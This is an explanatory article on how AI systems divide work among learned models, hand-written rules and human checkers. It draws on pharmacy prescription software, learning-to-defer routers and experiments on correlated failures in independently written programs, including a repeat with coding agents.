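# Dividing Work Between Learned, Hand-Engineered and Human Parts of AI Systems

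## What do learned, hand-engineered and human parts do well, and how does each fail?

Many AI systems combine three kinds of parts. A *learned component*, such as a neural network or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. A *hand-engineered component* follows rules, equations or program code that people wrote. A *human checker* reviews or approves the system's output, or can override it. The usual advice is to give each task to the part that does it best. How far that advice holds depends on how each kind of part fails and how the designer connects them.

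At Amazon Pharmacy, for example, prescriptions arrive with directions in the doctor's own shorthand. A technician retypes the directions in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a program that drafts the directions for the technician. A small language model picks out the dose, the route (by mouth, say), the frequency and a few other items. Program code then uses a drug database to assemble these items into a sentence, and applies five safety rules that the developers wrote with pharmacists. The code withholds the draft if, for instance, the items conflict with the database, the frequency is missing, or the drug is a tablet and there is no dose. A system that proposed doses, rather than reading ones a doctor had already chosen as MEDIC does,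 would also need rules with numerical limits.

During a trial in the live pharmacy, near-misses in the directions (errors that someone caught and corrected before they reached the patient) fell by 33% compared with the older software. The result is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The count also includes only the errors that somebody caught, so it would have fallen too if the pharmacists had become less attentive over the same period.

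### Learned components

Designers use learned components for images, speech and free text because these components are trained on examples and don't need a list of every form the input can take. Nobody could list every way a doctor might abbreviate "twice a day", or every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian. Systems built on written rules cope badly with the large streams of sensor data that a car or robot has to process, according to *Combined use of knowledge and data* (2023), a summary from acatech, the German academy of engineering.

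The training examples also serve as the component's specification, and they never cover everything. Training normally lowers the average error, and rare cases contribute little to it. Learning methods therefore tend to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. The lower accuracy can go unnoticed until the mix of cases changes, for example when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. A component can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

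A learned component may give little sign that an input is unlike those it was trained on. Pais and colleagues trained a second model on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and the versions that pharmacists had approved. On the roughly 80% of test prescriptions where MEDIC's rules let a draft through, the second model had a little over half as many potential near-misses as MEDIC. On the rest, which were harder, it still produced directions, with misleadingly high confidence scores. Over all 1,200 test prescriptions, it had about one and a half times as many potential near-misses as MEDIC. The comparison somewhat favors MEDIC, because a withheld draft is not counted as an error, even though a technician must then type the directions and may also make a mistake.

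Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, but dosing mistakes still occur. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study that found OpenEvidence had recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. OpenEvidence's maker says almost two-thirds of US physicians use it. One error does not show how often the tool fails, only that wide use by professionals has not removed the problem.

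### Hand-engineered components

A written rule gives the same answer to the same input until someone edits it, and anyone who can read it can find out why it fired. People can also examine it before it runs. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a hospital where pharmacists draft each alert and a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists validates it. A typical criterion is a prescription for more than 1000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, three times a day.

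A rule has no response to circumstances that its writers left out. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine cases in which medical software ignored or mishandled the route by which a patient takes a drug. One alert was meant to fire for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline by any route. In 2021 the US regulator approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes but took nothing to help them quit. The software did not crash, and the rule ran exactly as written. One of the researchers found the problem after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and deciding to check.

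A single setting may also suit some drugs and not others. A duplicate-drug warning should normally not appear when a patient uses an antifungal shampoo and takes the same antifungal by mouth. One organisation had configured its warning to ignore all duplicates with different routes, so it gave no warning when a patient already on an oral blood thinner received an injectable one, which was probably a mistake. The opposite setting would have bothered doctors about every steroid cream. Because the right setting differs from drug to drug, somebody has to write down each exception.

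Rule errors that trigger unwanted alerts are easier to find than those that suppress needed ones, because clinicians can only comment on alerts they see. Several of Wright and colleagues' cases came to light because irritated clinicians left comments as they overrode the alert ("cyclosporine is eye drops!").

### Human checkers

People bring knowledge that nobody entered into the system. The Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a clinical pharmacist on a ward round who saw two drugs for preventing stroke and heart attack on a patient's medication list, with no apparent reason for either. She checked and found that the patient was not taking them. The next day she saw another patient's list with three blood pressure drugs and a contraceptive that nobody had prescribed for that patient. She had uncovered a fault in health records with effects across the country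 by noticing, without an alert, that the drugs did not fit the patient in front of her.

The same people get tired, work under time pressure and differ in judgement. They also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call *automation bias*. An overdose at a San Francisco hospital in 2013 shows several of these weaknesses in a system with no learned component. A 16-year-old who should have had one antibiotic tablet received 38½. According to the ophthalmology magazine EyeWorld, the error began with a default setting that put the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. A warning appeared, but the physician, who had many other tasks, dismissed it as another nuisance alert. A dispensing robot then packed the tablets as a single dose. In the view of the blog Rough Type, a human pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have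 noticed something wrong at that step. The nurse doubted the number. GBH's *when technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts that she scanned the barcode, the scan confirmed the dose, and she gave the patient the tablets. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

### Four ways to connect the parts

In *routing*, the system sends each case to one part, which alone decides it. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* describes a pilot of this kind that Utah began in January 2026. An AI system renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs, and once a physician has overseen the first 250 renewals, no human reviews its individual decisions. Clinicians still handle prescriptions for other drugs.

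In a *chain*, one part's output becomes the next part's input. Perception software in a self-driving car locates the surrounding objects, planning software chooses a path around them, and control software steers the car along that path. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planning software may choose a path through where the pedestrian is standing, even if it has no faults of its own.

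A *guard* checks another part's proposed output or action and can block or replace it. A *fallback* is the simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over after a rejection. MEDIC's five safety rules are a guard on its language model. When the rules block a draft, the fallback is for the technician to type the directions by hand. The pharmacist who reviews the result is also a guard.

A learned part can also act as a guard. MEDIC's second function uses the language model to help check the technician's work. The software compares the typed directions with the doctor's original and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of past errors in an offline test, though its performance in live use differed. Pharmacists had already caught every error in the test, so the test doesn't measure how well MEDIC catches the errors they miss, for which an extra check would be most valuable.

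In a *vote*, several parts judge the same case and a fixed procedure combines their answers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used one in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* to get a reliable verdict on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. Two supervising pharmacists assessed each prescription independently, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements.

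Real systems mix these arrangements. MEDIC is a chain with a guard inside it and a human guard at the end.

### Terms for failure

A checker raises a *false alarm* when it rejects something or intervenes though nothing was wrong, and a *missed error* is a fault that it lets through. In Liu and colleagues' study, the experts judged 62 of the 213 prescriptions faulty. Two junior pharmacists, working without AI, missed 28 of those 62 (45%) and raised false alarms on 9 of the 151 sound ones (6%). A language model supplied with the drugs' package inserts missed none when it worked alone, but it raised 15 false alarms (10%). The study is small, and its sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so neither set of figures would apply to a whole hospital. It does show why a single accuracy score describes a checker poorly. False alarms take up time, and they also lead people who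 see too many to begin overriding the warnings that matter. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions whose alerts doctors had overridden, in which many of the patients had received an overdose.

The *failure probability on demand* is the chance that a component fails on a case, or demand, drawn at random from those it has to handle. Engineers of safety-critical systems state requirements this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a harmful behaviour that occurs no more than once in a million demands. The probability depends on the cases as well as the component, so it can change even when the component does not. For example, when MEDIC's rules withhold drafts for the difficult fifth of prescriptions, the remaining drafts are more reliable, but the technician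 has a harder set of directions to type without help.

For this reason, a claim about reliability should include the conditions under which it holds. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The National Academies' example is a driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. For MEDIC, the domain amounts to electronic prescriptions with single-line directions. More than 98% of the pharmacy's directions are single-line, but the multi-line ones carry a higher risk of error.

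A *common cause* is a shared source of failure, such as the same sensor, specification or training data. In the San Francisco overdose, the robot and the barcode scan both relied on the electronic order, which contained the mistake. The scan seemed to the nurse like a second opinion on the dose, but it could only repeat the order. Both machines worked as intended, which makes the accident what Bloomfield and Rushby call a *system failure*, where components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated.

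The usual advice for routing, which is to find out which part does better on each type of case and send those cases there, is fairly easy to apply. Choosing a guard is different because the guard must catch another part's errors. A pharmacist with an excellent record may still overlook the errors that a language model tends to make, and when both fail on the same case (a *joint failure*), the error reaches the patient. Their average accuracies don't show how often that will happen. Does "give each task to the part that does it better" still work when the parts must cover each other's failures?

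## When is it right to give each task to whichever part does it better?

The advice to give each task to whichever part does it better is best known from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Fitts and nine other psychologists wanted to know which jobs in air traffic control should go to people and which to machines, so they wrote 11 statements about what each did better.

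*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples, and exercising judgement. It describes machines as better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

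Several entries in the 1951 list by Fitts's group are out of date, because learned components now perceive patterns and generalise from examples, two abilities the list assigned to people. The group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. But updating the list would not fix the rule many readers took from it, which was to give each function to whichever side is better at it. That rule gives no useful answer when one side is better at everything but has too little time to do it all.

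### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy has 1,100 prescriptions to check in a day, a model that can check any of them at once, and a pharmacist with 300 minutes to spare. These figures are invented:

| Kind of case | Number | Model's error rate | Pharmacist's error rate | Pharmacist's time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 1 minute |
| Unusual | 100 | 20% | 8% | 3 minutes |

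The pharmacist is better at both kinds, so on a literal reading of Fitts's list she should check everything. That would leave 18 expected errors, but it would take her 1,300 minutes.

Without the pharmacist, the model makes 20 errors on the routine cases and 20 on the unusual ones, 40 in all. If the pharmacist spends her 300 minutes on routine cases, she checks 300 of them and prevents 3 errors, which leaves 37. If she spends them on unusual cases, she checks all 100 and prevents 12 errors, which leaves 28.

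Each minute of her time lowers the chance of an error by one percentage point on routine cases and by four points on unusual cases, where she lowers it by 12 points in three minutes. In economists' terms, she has an *absolute advantage* in both kinds of work and a *comparative advantage* in the unusual cases. The model has a comparative advantage in the routine cases, even though it is worse at them than she is.

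### A rule for a single case

Real prescriptions aren't labelled "routine" or "unusual", so a router has to decide from the case itself. The oldest rule for this is the *reject option*, which C. K. Chow studied in papers of 1957 and 1970. The model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty *c*, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. It should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when that chance is at least 90%.

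Chow's rule applies the same fixed penalty whenever the model passes on a case, no matter who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the kind that has no pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is worse than the model at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable answer. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the expected loss if the person who takes over decides, and called the method *learning to defer*. This method reduces to Chow's rule when that loss is the same for every case.

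Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the best possible rule when every wrong answer counts as one error. For a case *x*, let *m(x)* be the probability that the model's best answer is wrong, *h(x)* the probability that the person is wrong, and *c(x)* the cost of asking the person, in the same unit. The system should hand the case over when

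*m(x)* > *h(x)* + *c(x)*.

The person may have information that the router lacks, such as how the patient looks, so *h(x)* is the person's average error rate over all cases in which the router receives the same input.

The division of work in the pharmacy follows from this rule if each minute of the pharmacist's time is counted as *p* errors. An unusual case should go to her when 0.20 > 0.08 + 3*p*, which holds when *p* is below 0.04. A routine case should go to her when 0.02 > 0.01 + *p*, which holds when *p* is below 0.01. Any *p* between 0.01 and 0.04 therefore gives her only the unusual cases, which fill her 300 minutes. When *p* is zero she gets every case, so giving each task to the better performer is right when there is no penalty for using that performer's time.

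The rule of giving each task to whichever part does it better ignores whether the parts fail on the same cases. Of the 100 unusual prescriptions, the model would get 20 wrong and the pharmacist 8. Her 8 may all be among the model's 20, or none may be. If she decides all 100, there will be 8 errors either way, because nobody uses the model's answers.

Joint failures limit how much a better router could help. A perfect router would send every unusual case to whichever of the two would get it right, so the only errors left would be those that both would make. There could be anywhere from 0 to 8 of these.

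### How a router learns, and how it fails

The simplest router in Madras and colleagues' paper sets two thresholds on the model's score for a yes-or-no question. The system answers no below the lower threshold, answers yes above the upper one, and passes the case to a person in between. Madras and colleagues also trained a neural network to decide when to pass, using the case itself as well as the score, because a person's reliability may depend on features of the case that the score does not reflect.

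Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a "defer" output to a network that sorts cases into categories. Each training example includes the case, the correct answer and the person's answer. Training on an example raises the output for the correct category, and also raises the "defer" output if the person answered correctly. In use, the system chooses the category with the highest output, or passes the case to the person if "defer" is highest.

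With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for the best category becomes proportional to the model's chance of being right, and the output for "defer" becomes proportional to the pharmacist's. If the model's best answer on an unusual prescription is right 80% of the time and the pharmacist is right 92% of the time, the best category gets a share of 0.80/1.92, or about 0.42, and "defer" gets 0.92/1.92, or about 0.48, so the system hands the case to the pharmacist. It would also hand over routine cases, where the model is right 98% of the time and the pharmacist 99%, unless the designer adds the cost of the pharmacist's time to the training loss.

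When the model and the router are trained together, the model can use its limited capacity on the cases that the person handles less well. Mozannar and Sontag compared this with training a model and a predictor of the person's accuracy separately, then sending a case to the person when the predictor was more confident than the model. In place of a person, they used an artificial expert that classified small photographs perfectly in five of ten categories and guessed in the rest. With only 2,000 training images, the whole system was 70.1% accurate with joint training and 62.3% accurate with separate training.

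A second test used real people's mistakes. Fifty crowd workers had labelled each photograph, and the "expert" answer was a random draw from their labels, which was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system was right 96.3% of the time. Its model decided about half of the photographs and was right on 99.2% of those, so the people were right on only about 93% of the photographs they received, presumably because the photographs that were easy for the model were also easy for people. The separate method reached 95.1%, about the same as the crowd workers on their own, so its weaker router had cancelled the benefit of having two parts.

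In the pharmacy, suppose the router recognises only half of the unusual prescriptions. The pharmacist makes 4 errors on the 50 she receives. The model makes 10 on the 50 that the router missed and 20 on the routine cases, for a total of 34. The pharmacist still has 150 of her 300 minutes left, and if she spends them on randomly picked prescriptions from the rest, the total falls to about 32. With no router, spending all 300 minutes on randomly picked prescriptions would leave about 35 errors. A router that misses half the unusual cases therefore gives less than half the improvement over random picking that a perfect router would.

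A router can also fail completely. When Mozannar and Sontag trained one with their version of Madras and colleagues' loss, it learned never to defer. The model fit its training images almost perfectly, so its loss on them fell towards zero while the person's stayed the same, and nothing in the training data favoured deferring to the person. A router that relies on a model's own confidence can also choose badly, as one using the scores from Pais and colleagues' second model would have done on hard prescriptions.

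Later researchers have worked on the training methods, and the mathematical guarantees still depend on which method is used. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the earlier training losses lack a property called realizable consistency. Without it, training may fail to find an error-free division of the cases even when the model and router could carry one out.

A router that reduces total errors may also shift errors onto particular groups of people. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets, and compared how often each wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English and in other English. The two rates differed by about 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. When the more confident of the two decided each tweet, the difference was 45 points, which a designer would not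 have expected from the separate results of the model and the person.

### What the rule takes for granted

The designer has to know how well each part does on each kind of case, not just its average. The crowd workers who were right 95.2% of the time overall were right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. To learn such differences, a router needs people's answers to cases whose correct answers are also known. To reduce the expense, Mozannar and Sontag used people's answers for only 5,000 photographs, then trained a second network to predict when people would be wrong and used its predictions for another 50,000. They still had the correct answer for every photograph, whereas a pharmacy may have a record of only the errors that somebody caught.

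Routing also works badly when a case needs knowledge from both the model and the person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an artificial task with four possible answers and two clues. The model sees one clue and the person sees the other, so neither can reliably work out the answer. Even an ideal router, which picked the correct prediction whenever either had made it, could not make up for the missing information. A real case might be a dose that looks wrong only to someone who knows both the drug's interactions, which are in the model's database, and what the patient told the pharmacist. Sending the case to either one leaves the other's evidence unused. Combining their evidence helps most when the *information overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, is low.

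Handing a case over takes time as well. If the pharmacist needs two extra minutes to understand each unusual prescription, she can check 60 of them instead of 100, and the expected total rises from 28 errors to about 33. Someone taking over a car on a motorway or an aircraft in trouble may not have two minutes. Fitts's group observed that a controller can make sensible decisions in an emergency only if they already understand the current traffic and what happened shortly before.

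The rule also treats *h(x)*, the person's error rate, as a fixed fact about the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that work on learning to defer takes how people decide as given from outside the model. There is good evidence that people's performance changes even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Among people who had labelled the small photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

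Their router accounts for whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. In the photograph test, these changes followed the records of real annotators. They report that the new router consistently beat a standard one that ignored time.

The method has a gap that would matter in a hospital. The router measures a person's performance only on the cases it sends them, and it uses the last result until it sends another. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it may continue to treat her as tired after she has rested. Because every expert in these tests was simulated, none could react to the mix of cases the router sent.

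### Does the division change the people?

The best-known critics of Fitts's list argue either that people change when a machine takes over part of their work, or that designers should not compare people with machines at all. Jordan made the second argument in 1963. According to de Winter and Dodou, he accepted every fact on the list but rejected the comparison. He argued that to compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, and any work described that way can be given to a machine, which leaves no need for the person. He saw people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. Fitts had noticed a similar paradox in 1962, and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

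Learned components have weakened part of Jordan's argument. Engineers can now train a network on examples of a task that nobody can describe exactly, and they can compare its errors with a radiologist's on the same X-rays without describing the network in human terms or the radiologist in machine terms. His point about flexibility holds up better, because error rates cover only the cases that somebody thought to score. No system had flagged the medication lists that led the hospital pharmacist to discover a nationwide fault in health records. A pharmacist who sees only 100 flagged prescriptions can't notice something odd in the other 1,000, and the calculation of 28 errors omits anything she might have noticed there.

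In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods object to the idea that a machine can simply replace a person in one task. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to stop refining lists of who does what and ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist's 8% error rate on unusual prescriptions dates from when she saw ten routine prescriptions for every unusual one. Now she sees 100 unusual ones in a row. She may get better with practice, or she may tire and lose her sense of what a normal prescription looks like. If her error rate rose to 14%, the total would be 34 errors instead of 28. If it rose above 17%, her time would be better spent on the routine cases, provided her error rate on those stayed at 1%. And if her job became watching the model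 instead of deciding cases, her attention and skill might decline, as Fitts's group had warned.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They think it should be used to explain how designers have divided work, not to decide how to divide it in the next design. They find that it meets six criteria from cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They also argue that theories about complementarity do not settle whether a designer should automate a particular function, and are hard to prove wrong.

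Somebody always has to decide who does what, such as which prescriptions a pharmacist opens. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress on this question after more than 60 years. A theory can correctly predict what engineers automate without showing that they chose well.

De Winter and Dodou's summary of the list also conflicts with the pharmacy example. They say that a function must be automated if the machine surpasses the human, and that otherwise automating it makes no sense. The model is less accurate than the pharmacist on every kind of prescription, yet it should decide 1,000 of the 1,100. They do count speed and cost as part of performance, and by that measure the model may surpass her on routine cases. But then the designer has to know what her time is worth, which depends on what else she could be doing and can't be worked out from a list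 of abilities.

Dekker and Woods's objection means that *h(x)* may depend on which cases the person receives, though it does not make the hand-over rule wrong. Some researchers have begun to account for this. Mou and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who model a person's accuracy as a function of the work already done and train the router to take it into account. This covers fatigue over a shift, but not skills that grow or fade over months. For those, a designer has to measure people's error rates again after they have worked under the new arrangement for a while.

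## What changes when one part must catch another's mistakes?

A router can compare parts by their error rates on each kind of case, but a checker can only help with the cases that another part gets wrong. Its performance on those cases can differ widely from its average performance.

### Two checkers for one model

In another invented example, a model handles 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The designer can add one of two checkers, S or W, to catch these errors, and compares them by planting known errors in test cases. S misses 5% of the planted errors and W misses 20%. The designer therefore expects S to miss 50 of the model's 1,000 errors and W to miss 200.

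In use, checker S misses 60% of the model's errors. Cases that are hard for the model are also hard for S, perhaps because both learned from similar data, and the planted errors were mostly in easier cases. Checker W works differently and still misses 20%.

| Checker | Planted errors missed | Model's real errors missed | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5% | 60% | 600 |
| W | 20% | 20% | 200 |

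The checker with the better test result leaves three times as many errors. In general,

*P(both fail)* = *P(model fails)* × *P(checker fails, given that the model has failed)*.

For S this is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 600 cases in 100,000. A designer can use the checker's average failure rate as the last term only if the failures are *statistically independent*, meaning that knowing one part has failed does not change the chance that the other fails. Without independence, the average rates only limit how often both parts can fail together. If each part fails on 1% of cases, both may fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of cases, whereas independence would give 0.01%.

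### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in *N-version programming*, which researchers proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one in a thousand inputs and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one in a million.

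Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that having separate teams write versions of the same program does not make the versions' failures independent. They defined θ(x) as the chance that input *x* causes a failure in a version picked at random from all those that programmers might write. If 100 teams wrote the program and 30 of their versions failed on *x*, θ(x) would be about 0.3.

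For one particular input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives *E*[θ²], where *E* stands for the average. The variance of θ, which measures how much it differs between inputs, is by definition *E*[θ²] − *E*[θ]². Therefore

*P(both fail)* = *E*[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the figure we would get if versions failed independently, because *E*[θ] is the probability that a typical version fails on a demand. The variance is never negative, so the real figure is at least that high.

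Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A typical version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2,500 in a million inputs overall. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on only 25 in a million (0.005 × 0.005), which is 100 times fewer. The rates differ because the first version's failure shows that the input is hard, so the second version has a 50% chance of failing too, rather than 0.5%.

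Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if the probability of failure, θ, is the same for practically every input, which would require a task with no part harder than the rest.

Their formula also covers a majority vote. On an input with difficulty θ, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 0.2, this is about 0.10, so voting roughly halves the failures. When θ is 0.5, the probability is also 0.5, so voting doesn't help, and when θ is higher, voting makes failure more likely. Voting therefore reduces only the mistakes that fewer than half of programmers would make.

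The formula explains joint failures better than it predicts them. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that nobody can estimate θ(x) for a new project without commissioning many versions.

### How a different method can help

Designers can also make the versions differ on purpose, for example by requiring other programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The chance that a version from each method fails is then

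*P(both fail)* = *E*[θA] *E*[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. When it is negative, two versions, one from each method, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

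In the numerical example, suppose method B also fails half the time on 1% of inputs, but none of these are hard for method A. Each method is as reliable as before, and the two never fail together. The covariance is −0.000025, which cancels the first term. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, both fail on 1,250 inputs in a million, still 50 times the figure for independent failures. The two do as well as independent methods only if they share at most one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

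*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a real example of negative covariance. Researchers measured how often pairs of faults in nuclear reactor shutdown programs caused failures on the same input. Some pairs coincided far less often than independence predicts. In these pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so at least one of the two programs always gave the correct answer.

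Low correlation isn't enough if one part fails too often. In the example, two versions from method A fail together on 0.25% of inputs. If the designer replaces one with a program that fails at random on 60% of all inputs, its failures are independent of A's, but the pair now fails together on 0.3% of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two methods that are each worse than the best available make a better pair because they differ more. This is why checker W beats checker S. But the researchers saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application before measuring it.

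When programs fail on different inputs, a majority vote among them can fail more often than any one of them does. Suppose program A fails on inputs 1 and 2, program B on 2 and 3, and program C on 1 and 3. Each program fails on two inputs, but the vote fails on all three because two of the programs are wrong each time.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They published the full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version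 had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

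Some of the students had made the same mistake. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of those values. Sharing a classroom does not explain the shared mistakes, because in the researchers' preliminary analysis every fault found in more than one program involved programs from both universities.

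Their counts contain a real version of checkers S and W. Take program 8, from Virginia, as the part that does the work, and consider two of the Irvine programs as its checker:

| Checker | Its own failures in a million tests | Program 8's 323 failures on which it also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 |
| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 |

Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs and failed about ten times as often as program 20. But of the 323 tests that program 8 got wrong, program 22 got 287 right and program 20 got none right. A designer who chose the more accurate of the two to check program 8 would therefore have chosen the worse checker.

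### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the study. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually, that the task was too small, that the testing was inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published method, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies that reported failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also cause failures on the same input. A later study organised by NASA, which used a method close to the critics' and had one of them on its team, also found that failures were not independent.

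Another objection was to how Knight and Leveson defined joint failure. They counted one whenever two programs were wrong on the same test, even if their outputs differed. One critic replied that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system is supposed to keep working, and it can't if most of its versions are wrong. They are right about systems that must act, such as a missile launcher or an aircraft. The objection is stronger when a checker only has to notice that something is wrong, because it can still see that two wrong answers differ. Program 20 may have revealed some of program 8's failures this way, though the counts do not show how many.

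Bishop raises a more technical doubt. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. Unrelated mistakes in two programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. Bishop thinks the task may be close to a worst case for this effect. But dependent failures also limited the gains in later experiments whose tasks allowed little of this effect, so it can't be the whole explanation.

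N-version programming greatly improved average reliability in Knight and Leveson's data. Single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of tests, while majority votes of three failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming fails, so their finding is narrower than its reputation. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of the three-program systems were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a particular system may not be more reliable even though the average is.

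About half of the faults in the students' programs involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be more likely to survive debugging, because the person writing the tests may share the programmers' misconception. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a related trade-off: debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. A team that corrects a model and its checker with the same test cases may face the same trade-off.

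### The same task with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), using AI systems that write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to 23 language models working through five coding tools, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran a million more tests on those.

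Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to reduce these shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs used different languages and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

One mistake accounts for most of this. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when, for instance, they are almost in a line. These programs therefore treated some points that fit as if they did not.

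Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues measured this by taking the majority output of each of the 17,296 possible groups. They call this result the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents.

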